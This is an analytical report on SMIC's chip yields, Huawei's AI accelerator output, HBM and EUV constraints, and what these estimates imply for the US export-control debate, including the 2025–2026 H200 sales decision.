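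Huawei finances Chinese lithography suppliers and is pushing their tools into SMIC, as Stanciuc reported in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times. The most prominent of these machines contains lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. Its makers may therefore struggle to build many more, even if it works well.

Untested tools can lower yield at first, because engineers have to work out whether a fault comes from the tool or the process. TrendForce, summarising Nikkei, reports that the memory maker JHICC has become an important site for testing domestic equipment on a working production line. SMIC can then install tools after some of their early problems have been fixed.

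Export controls also slow the toolmakers. Allen says they can no longer legally obtain American components or technical expertise. But Patel and colleagues point out that suppliers in countries without these controls, such as Switzerland's VAT Group, can still ship critical parts.

### Huawei's own factories

According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from practically nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest customer. They say that some of the tools go into Huawei's own factories and others are bought to be copied. Huawei created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to do the copying. SiCarrier had recently raised $2.8 billion, which Patel and colleagues believe is also paying for factories that Huawei owns and staffs.

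Huawei-linked factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026, according to some reports. In February 2026, Nikkei gave a more modest account, describing one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot production and another, Dongguan Guangmao, as aiming to make chips more advanced than 10nm. It described neither as producing in volume, and SMIC made the Kirin 9030 that TechInsights and SemiAnalysis took apart. The forecast that Huawei would overtake SMIC in 2026 was probably premature.

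Huawei's factories could still help SMIC. Patel and colleagues expect the two companies to work together on yields and the next process. A pilot line can test a risky change without using wafers that SMIC needs for customers. Huawei also designs the chips, so it can alter a layout that often fails.

N+3 depends on cooperation between SMIC and Huawei's designers. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC saves space by using a narrower isolating gap between neighbouring cells than older processes did. This makes a transistor's behaviour depend more on what lies next to it. SMIC has to control this effect and give the designers accurate models of it, or chips may be too slow even if they have no defects.

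The disadvantage is that Huawei's factories compete with SMIC for scarce inspection tools and experienced engineers. Any machine that SiCarrier takes apart to copy also can't be used to make chips.

### Does spreading the process slow learning?

SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to HLMC, part of the Hua Hong group, and Ahmad and Wagner say it is doing so at the government's direction. Hua Hong previously specialised in older processes, but Nikkei reports that central and local governments are pressing leading chipmakers to expand advanced production.

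The transfer to HLMC will probably lower the average yield at first. Two etching machines of the same model can behave differently, and HLMC will have its own mix of equipment, so its engineers must adjust hundreds of steps in the process. Any SMIC engineers who help them will have less time for SMIC's own lines. Inspection tools will also be divided between sites. The 2025 equipment transfer, by contrast, concentrated tools from several factories in SN2.

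A second factory could later speed up learning, because two sites can test different changes at the same time, but only if they share the results. If two factories each run 10,000 wafers a month and pool their data, engineers can learn roughly as much as they would from one factory running 20,000. Without sharing data, each factory takes twice as long to gather the same evidence.

SMIC has little commercial reason to share much with HLMC, a rival. It could hand over the documented process but withhold much of its engineers' practical knowledge, and HLMC could keep its own improvements secret. Beijing might force them to cooperate, or a customer that ordered from both could compare their test results. Unless one of these happens, spreading the process is likely to increase China's total output sooner than it improves yield.

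Leaks will also become harder to interpret once HLMC is in production. A yield reported for N+2 or N+3 has so far meant SMIC's yield, but a source could then be describing either company's.

### N+4 and N+5

When a factory moves to a denser process, only some of what it has learned still applies. N+3 has the same M3 pitch as N+2, for example, so SMIC can reuse much of its experience with that layer. The tighter layers below it need new work.

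Ahmad and Wagner project that a future N+4, made without EUV, could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's N5. The figure is an estimate based on the dimensions of N+3, not a published SMIC plan.

| | N+3 (measured) | N+4 (projected) | N+5 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 137.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Standard cell height | 228 nm | 198 nm | 170 nm |
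| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 54 nm | 53 nm |
| M2 pitch | 40 nm | About 35 nm | Looser than N+4 |

N+4 would need SAQP for the M2 wiring layer as well as M0. It would probably need it for M1 too, unless SMIC loosened M1's pitch and accepted less flexible wiring. Each layer that moves from SADP to SAQP can add up to three masks, so moving both M1 and M2 could add up to six.

Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer than N+3 did, cost more and leave less room for error, but they do not predict a yield. By a rough calculation, a defect density of 0.3 per square centimetre would leave 30% of 400-square-millimetre dies free of defects. The same circuit on N+4 would cover about 329 square millimetres, which would raise the yield to 37% if the defect density stayed the same. But if each of six extra masks ruined 3% of the dies, the yield would fall back to 31%.

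Huawei may not use N+4's higher density to make smaller dies. The Kirin 9030 is almost the same size as its predecessor because Huawei used the space saved by N+3 for more cores and larger caches. If it does this again with N+4, performance per die would improve but yield would not.

The first phone with an N+3 chip came out more than two years after the first with an N+2 chip. If N+4 takes longer, its chips will not go on sale before 2028. TrendForce's estimate of around 20% yields on N+3 and N+4 therefore can't be based on volume production of N+4.

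N+5 would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. That would free space on the front, so SMIC could space some of the tightest wires farther apart, making them easier to print. But SMIC would also have to thin the wafer and align patterns on its two sides, which would create new ways to lose dies.

### When Chinese EUV could help

Allen cites a report that SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018. According to CSIS's sources, ASML was ready to ship such machines to China in early 2020. Export controls stopped the deliveries. Huawei has since set up research centres for chipmaking equipment in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and CSIS describes the company as working aggressively on a domestic alternative to ASML's EUV technology.

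Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, has confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). James reported in August that a Chinese prototype existed but had not made any chips. Jo was similarly cautious in October in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026).

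Huawei's roadmap has transistor density, counting stacked layers of silicon, rising from 215 million per square millimetre in 2030 to 295 million in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner suggest that a jump this large implies a third layer of circuitry, some use of EUV, or very aggressive DUV patterning. The roadmap is therefore consistent with EUV arriving around 2031, but Huawei could also reach its target without EUV.

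CSIS expects the lack of EUV to keep SMIC's 7nm yields for AI chips below TSMC's best. Yields may still be fairly high without it, since TSMC reported similar defect densities on its 7nm-class processes with and without EUV. EUV would matter more for a process like N+4, where it could replace several exposures with one. Yields still wouldn't improve immediately, because SMIC's engineers would have to learn to use a new light source, masks and light-sensitive materials.

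## What the estimates prove in the export-control debate

Supporters and critics of American export controls cite many of the same estimates of SMIC's progress and Huawei's output. These estimates firmly support the conclusion that Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia, and would still do so if SMIC's yield doubled. They are weaker evidence that the controls caused the gap, and weaker still about whether selling Nvidia's chips to China would slow Huawei down.

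### The case that the controls work

McGuire calls Huawei "evidence that the controls are working". In late 2025 the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and company roadmaps imply a ratio of seventeen by the second half of 2027. Huawei says it will make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but McGuire argues that Chinese factories can't make enough. His argument depends on Huawei's total output being limited, whatever the cause, and not on any particular yield at SMIC.

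Epoch AI takes a more qualified view, writing that export controls have not stopped Huawei but have made competing "far harder, slower, and more expensive". It expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

Gregory Allen agrees only in part. He credits the controls with holding SMIC at 7nm, but he argues in his CSIS paper that they can at best slow Huawei and that an American lead in AI of more than a year or two is unrealistic. He thinks the worst policy is strict rules with large loopholes and weak enforcement, which has most of the drawbacks of export controls and few of the benefits. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces the rules had fewer than 600 employees to cover all controlled products, not just chips.

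Patel and colleagues also think the controls have constrained China, but would adjust them as Chinese output changes. They would let Nvidia sell China a better chip only once Chinese companies could ship large numbers of chips comparable to the H20E, a version of Nvidia's China-market H20 with more memory. Under that policy, overestimating Huawei's output would lead Washington to approve better chips too early.

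### The case for selling American chips

Jensen Huang made the best-known case for selling to China while he was Nvidia's chief executive. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia's board has ruled out reinstating him, according to Duffy and Towfighi's *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang’s return as CEO during earnings call* (2026).

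David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that access to American chips discourages Chinese companies from trying to match Nvidia, according to Parameter, a stock-market news site. He has also warned that Huawei could come to dominate the market. Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official, rejects Sacks's argument because he expects China to develop its own chip industry whatever chips Washington allows it to buy.

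One version of the case against a ban relies on yield. Tom's Hardware writes that Chinese companies worked harder on their own accelerators after the 2022 bans, and that Huawei's look increasingly serviceable as its manufacturing partners improve their yields. If Huawei can soon meet China's needs, a ban costs Nvidia sales without depriving China of much.

Epoch AI thinks the export controls have hampered Huawei, but it describes a way they could also help the company. The controls push Chinese AI companies to run more of their work on Ascend accelerators. Those companies' engineers then find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and the accelerators become easier to use. Epoch AI says this process has barely begun. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers and still could not complete a training run. But the process doesn't require a high yield, because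 Huawei only needs to supply customers with enough accelerators to expose the faults.

### How the 200,000 figure reached Congress

In June 2025, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year. He was responding to lawmakers who feared that China was gaining ground. The number was reassuring, but Kessler warned against "a false sense of security", according to Bloomberg Law, and said China was catching up quickly.

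Two days earlier, Sacks had said that China was only three to six months behind the United States in AI, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Both claims could be true. Chinese companies have trained good models on Nvidia chips, so a strong Chinese model is poor evidence about SMIC's chipmaking. CSIS reports that DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

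By December 2025, US officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Outlook Business's *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* reports that the officials had concluded Huawei could expand much faster than previously estimated.

Better yield could explain only a small part of the jump from 200,000 accelerators to 3 million. That is a fifteenfold increase, and raising the die yield from 20% to 40% would only double output. SMIC would still have to increase the wafers it runs for the 910C from about 2,800 a month to 21,000. SMIC may have had the capacity for that, but Huawei did not have enough memory for that many accelerators. Kessler may also have left out accelerators with TSMC-made dies, in which case the two figures are not directly comparable.

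### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 accelerator to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds, according to Capacity. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell there, according to McGuire.

Trump had concluded that selling Nvidia's H200 to China carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems, according to a person familiar with the deliberations cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered options from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei. The House Select Committee on China quoted a report that officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72.

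That comparison is little help in estimating how much computing power China can produce. A CloudMatrix contains 384 accelerators and an NVL72 only 72, so Huawei needs more than five times as many for each system. At a 75% packaging yield, the logic dies for one CloudMatrix take 64 SMIC wafers if the die yield is 20%, or 32 if it is 40%. Huawei could build impressive systems at either die yield, but not many of them. Even in McGuire's most generous scenario, it would make fewer than 5,000 by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable systems.

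Under the foreign availability test in American export law, a control fails if buyers can get a comparable product from a non-American source in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that the 910C did not meet this standard, even as a substitute for the weaker H20. It expected Huawei's stockpiles of dies and memory to be enough for only about a million 910Cs. That forecast has held up well, since Patel and colleagues' figure for 2025 and Epoch AI's for 2026 add up to about 1.1 million.

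The White House also had reasons for the decision that did not depend on Huawei's output. Its spokesman Kush Desai said the administration wanted to ensure "the dominance of the American tech stack", according to Tom's Hardware. A better estimate of SMIC's yield might not have changed the decision.

### Would a doubled yield change the conclusion?

While HBM is scarce, doubling the die yield would mainly let Huawei make more 950PRs, which probably don't need HBM. Even if Huawei made twice as many 950PRs as planned, its computing output in 2026 would rise to only about 5.5% of Nvidia's.

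Yield matters much more if memory is plentiful. The table shows what Huawei could produce as a share of Nvidia's 2026 output if it had unlimited HBM and made only 910Cs. It uses a packaging yield of 75% and Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s.

| Wafers a month for the 910C | 20% die yield | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
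| 42,000 | 11% | 21% | 32% |

The scenario in the last row would use all the advanced capacity that Morgan Stanley expected in 2026, leaving SMIC none for phone processors. Even with that capacity and a 60% yield, Huawei would produce less than a third as much computing power as Nvidia. It would also need about 97 million stacks of HBM, more than seven times as many as China obtained before the stockpile began to run down.

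The conclusion that Huawei is far behind Nvidia is therefore safe at any plausible yield. Statements about the size of the gap are not.

### How McGuire's scenarios treat uncertainty

In McGuire's aggressive scenario, Huawei's computing output is about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The median scenario assumes half as many accelerators each year as the aggressive one, and Huawei's output falls to 1% of Nvidia's by 2027.

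McGuire doubles the median figures to allow for everything outsiders don't know, rather than modelling yield, wafers or memory. This is a reasonable way to test whether the conclusion is sensitive to Huawei's output, but it does not give the probability that the true figure lies between the median and the doubled figure.

The likely total for 2025 was close to the aggressive scenario, which served as the upper limit. Because that limit was nearly reached in the first year, it may be too low for later years.

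The scenarios also vary only the assumptions about Huawei. McGuire assumes that Nvidia's production rises by 50% a year, from 4.5 million accelerators in 2025 to about 10 million in 2027, and that Nvidia keeps moving to more powerful models. If Nvidia's computing output in 2027 were half what McGuire expects, Huawei's share in the aggressive scenario would be 4%. If Huawei also made twice as many accelerators as that scenario assumes, its share would be 8%.

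McGuire's main conclusion would hold even with errors this large. He claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output, and the arithmetic supports this. A hundredfold increase from the aggressive scenario's 800,000 accelerators in 2025 would be 80 million, which is 20 times that scenario's figure for 2027 and would give Huawei about 40% of Nvidia's computing power.

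The falling percentages can also obscure Huawei's growth. In the aggressive scenario, its computing output triples between 2025 and 2027, but its share falls because Nvidia's output grows roughly eightfold, partly through better chips. Huawei could not match that growth for long by raising the yield on an old design.

Epoch AI tests the same conclusion over a longer period. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

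### Nvidia's output, China's demand or China without controls?

Nvidia's total output is the right comparison for judging which country's companies can deploy more computing power. It is less useful for judging whether Huawei can replace Nvidia in China, because Nvidia sells worldwide, while Kessler expected most or all of Huawei's 2025 output to stay in China.

There is no reliable figure for Chinese demand, but past sales allow a rough estimate. Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. If Chinese customers wanted the same share of Nvidia's computing output in 2026, their demand would equal about 4.6 to 5.8 million H100s. Huawei's output, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, would then cover 15–19% of Chinese demand, even though it equals only 3.8% of Nvidia's output.

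SMIC's yield could determine whether Huawei can meet China's demand for AI chips once high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is plentiful. With 42,000 wafers a month and unlimited HBM, Huawei could meet about half of that demand at a 20% die yield and nearly all of it at 40%. This is the strongest reason for policymakers to care about the yield, but the calculation assumes a future in which SMIC uses all its advanced wafers for Ascend chips.

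Demand will also grow. McGuire argues that China's computing output is growing linearly while its needs grow exponentially, and cites a 4.2-fold annual increase in the computing power used for the largest training runs. That rate is a poor measure of total demand, because most customers do not train the largest models. But if total demand did grow that fast, doubling Huawei's output would cover only about six months of growth.

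Judging whether the controls work means comparing China today with what it would have been without them. Huawei was a strong competitor before it lost access to TSMC. Allen pointed out in his Senate testimony that Huawei's first 7nm AI accelerator came out in mid-2019, while Nvidia did not sell one until 2020. He thinks that without the ban on advanced AI chips, the first cluster of a million such chips would quite possibly have been in China. He also thinks it possible that Chinese chipmakers would be at or near parity with the world's best if they had been able to buy EUV machines. These are informed judgements that nobody can check against an outcome.

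Google is a crude benchmark, because export controls do not stop it from using TSMC or buying HBM. McGuire estimates that the AI chips Google made in 2025 had about 34% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei's had roughly 5%. The comparison suggests that the controls could explain much of Huawei's shortfall, but also that Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia without them.

### What yield reveals about each control

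People often discuss "the controls" as one policy, but SMIC's yield is evidence about only part of it.

| What Washington and its allies restrict | Better evidence of the effect | Does SMIC's die yield measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography and other chipmaking tools | Yield, wafer capacity and transistor density | Partly |
| Access to TSMC and other foreign chipmakers | Number of foreign-made dies reaching Huawei | No |
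| HBM | Stockpiles, smuggling and Chinese memory production | No |

Yield is an imperfect measure even of the effect of controls on chipmaking tools. TSMC got good yields on its first 7nm process without EUV, so the EUV ban is not necessarily the cause of a low yield at SMIC. CSIS's sources blamed a shortage of inspection and metrology tools. If they are right, the yield is better evidence about American restrictions on those tools than about the EUV ban.

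The EUV ban has a clearer effect on density. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin packs twice as many transistors into the same area as N+3, and a perfect yield at SMIC would not change that. Epoch AI expects this disadvantage to matter more as the memory gap narrows. It estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable HBM will be 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 and 11 times in 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Huawei could respond by putting more silicon in each accelerator, but that would require more good dies, so SMIC's yield would matter again.

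Huawei's Ascend sales in 2024 and 2025 are mainly evidence of its access to TSMC dies, which could account for nearly all of those sales. Critics who cite the sales as proof of Chinese self-sufficiency may be crediting SMIC with chips made in Taiwan. The sales do show that the ban on supplying Huawei had serious gaps until late 2024.

A large supply of HBM also got through before the HBM control began. News of the plan reached Bloomberg in August 2024, four months before the rule took effect, and CSIS criticizes the government for losing the element of surprise. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in the last month before the rule were enough for about 650,000 910Cs after packaging losses, which is as many as Patel and colleagues think Huawei shipped in all of 2025. Since then, the control has probably limited Huawei's output more than SMIC's yield has.

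Tighter enforcement would still matter, but Huawei would trail Nvidia even without it. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese producers in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Allen accepts that American restrictions made China more determined to replace foreign technology. He dates the change to April 2018, when Washington acted against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign involving more than 800 people to remove American suppliers, although no significant controls yet applied to it.

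Allen argues that determination is not enough. China came to dominate solar cells, and its electric-car makers caught up with Tesla, without American export controls to motivate them. He says a 2024 Bernstein Research analysis also shows that China's progress in each part of the chip industry depended more on technical difficulty and market structure than on how strict Washington's controls were.

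YMTC's campaign supports both sides to some extent. Fear of controls started it, as critics would expect, but lifting the rules now would not remove the fear that they might return.

A rising yield at SMIC cannot settle the argument, because yields also rise at companies that face no controls. The tool controls probably held SMIC's yield down, since with EUV machines and American engineers it would almost certainly have reached higher yields sooner. But the ban on supplying Huawei from abroad may have pushed the yield up. Huawei lost access to TSMC and had to bring its phone processors and later its AI chips to SMIC, and the extra production gave SMIC's engineers more chances to learn.

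### What happened when Washington allowed the sales

The H200 decision tested several of these arguments in practice. Washington began reviewing licence applications individually in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

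Beijing was the larger obstacle. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 accelerators, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

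On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation products to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Earlier in November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

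These two figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 each, the low end of Allen's range for leading AI chips, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 H200s. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored H200s as sales, or the report's figure may be too high.

If the 600,000 H200s exist, they matter more than a plausible improvement in SMIC's yield. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them would have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 production. Doubling the planned output of Ascend 950PRs would add less computing power than the H200s.

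Beijing's refusal weakens Sacks's argument, because permission to buy American chips did not make China dependent on them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware.

The refusal also counts against a prediction by some supporters of the controls. In 2025, McGuire thought China's rejection of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get a better chip, and Patel and colleagues expected the policy to change once Huawei ran out of HBM. China then got permission to buy a much better chip during a memory shortage, but still let in only a small number. McGuire had warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, but actual deliveries have been far below 3 million.

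Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia's computing power in data centres abroad. On 16 November, Washington issued rules restricting the use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that these rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. Congress has not yet passed the MATCH Act, which would tighten the rules on chipmaking tools.

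The Jefferies forecast suggests that Chinese companies may want far more computing power than Huawei can supply. Its lower end, $44 billion, is nearly four times what Huawei reportedly expects from AI chips in 2026 ($12 billion). At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a B300, a current Nvidia accelerator, $44 billion would buy 1.1 million of them. Matching their 4-bit performance would take more than 7 million Ascend 950s, about seven times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. The number of Ascends needed is probably lower, because some of Nvidia's lost revenue would come from networking equipment and from customers outside China.
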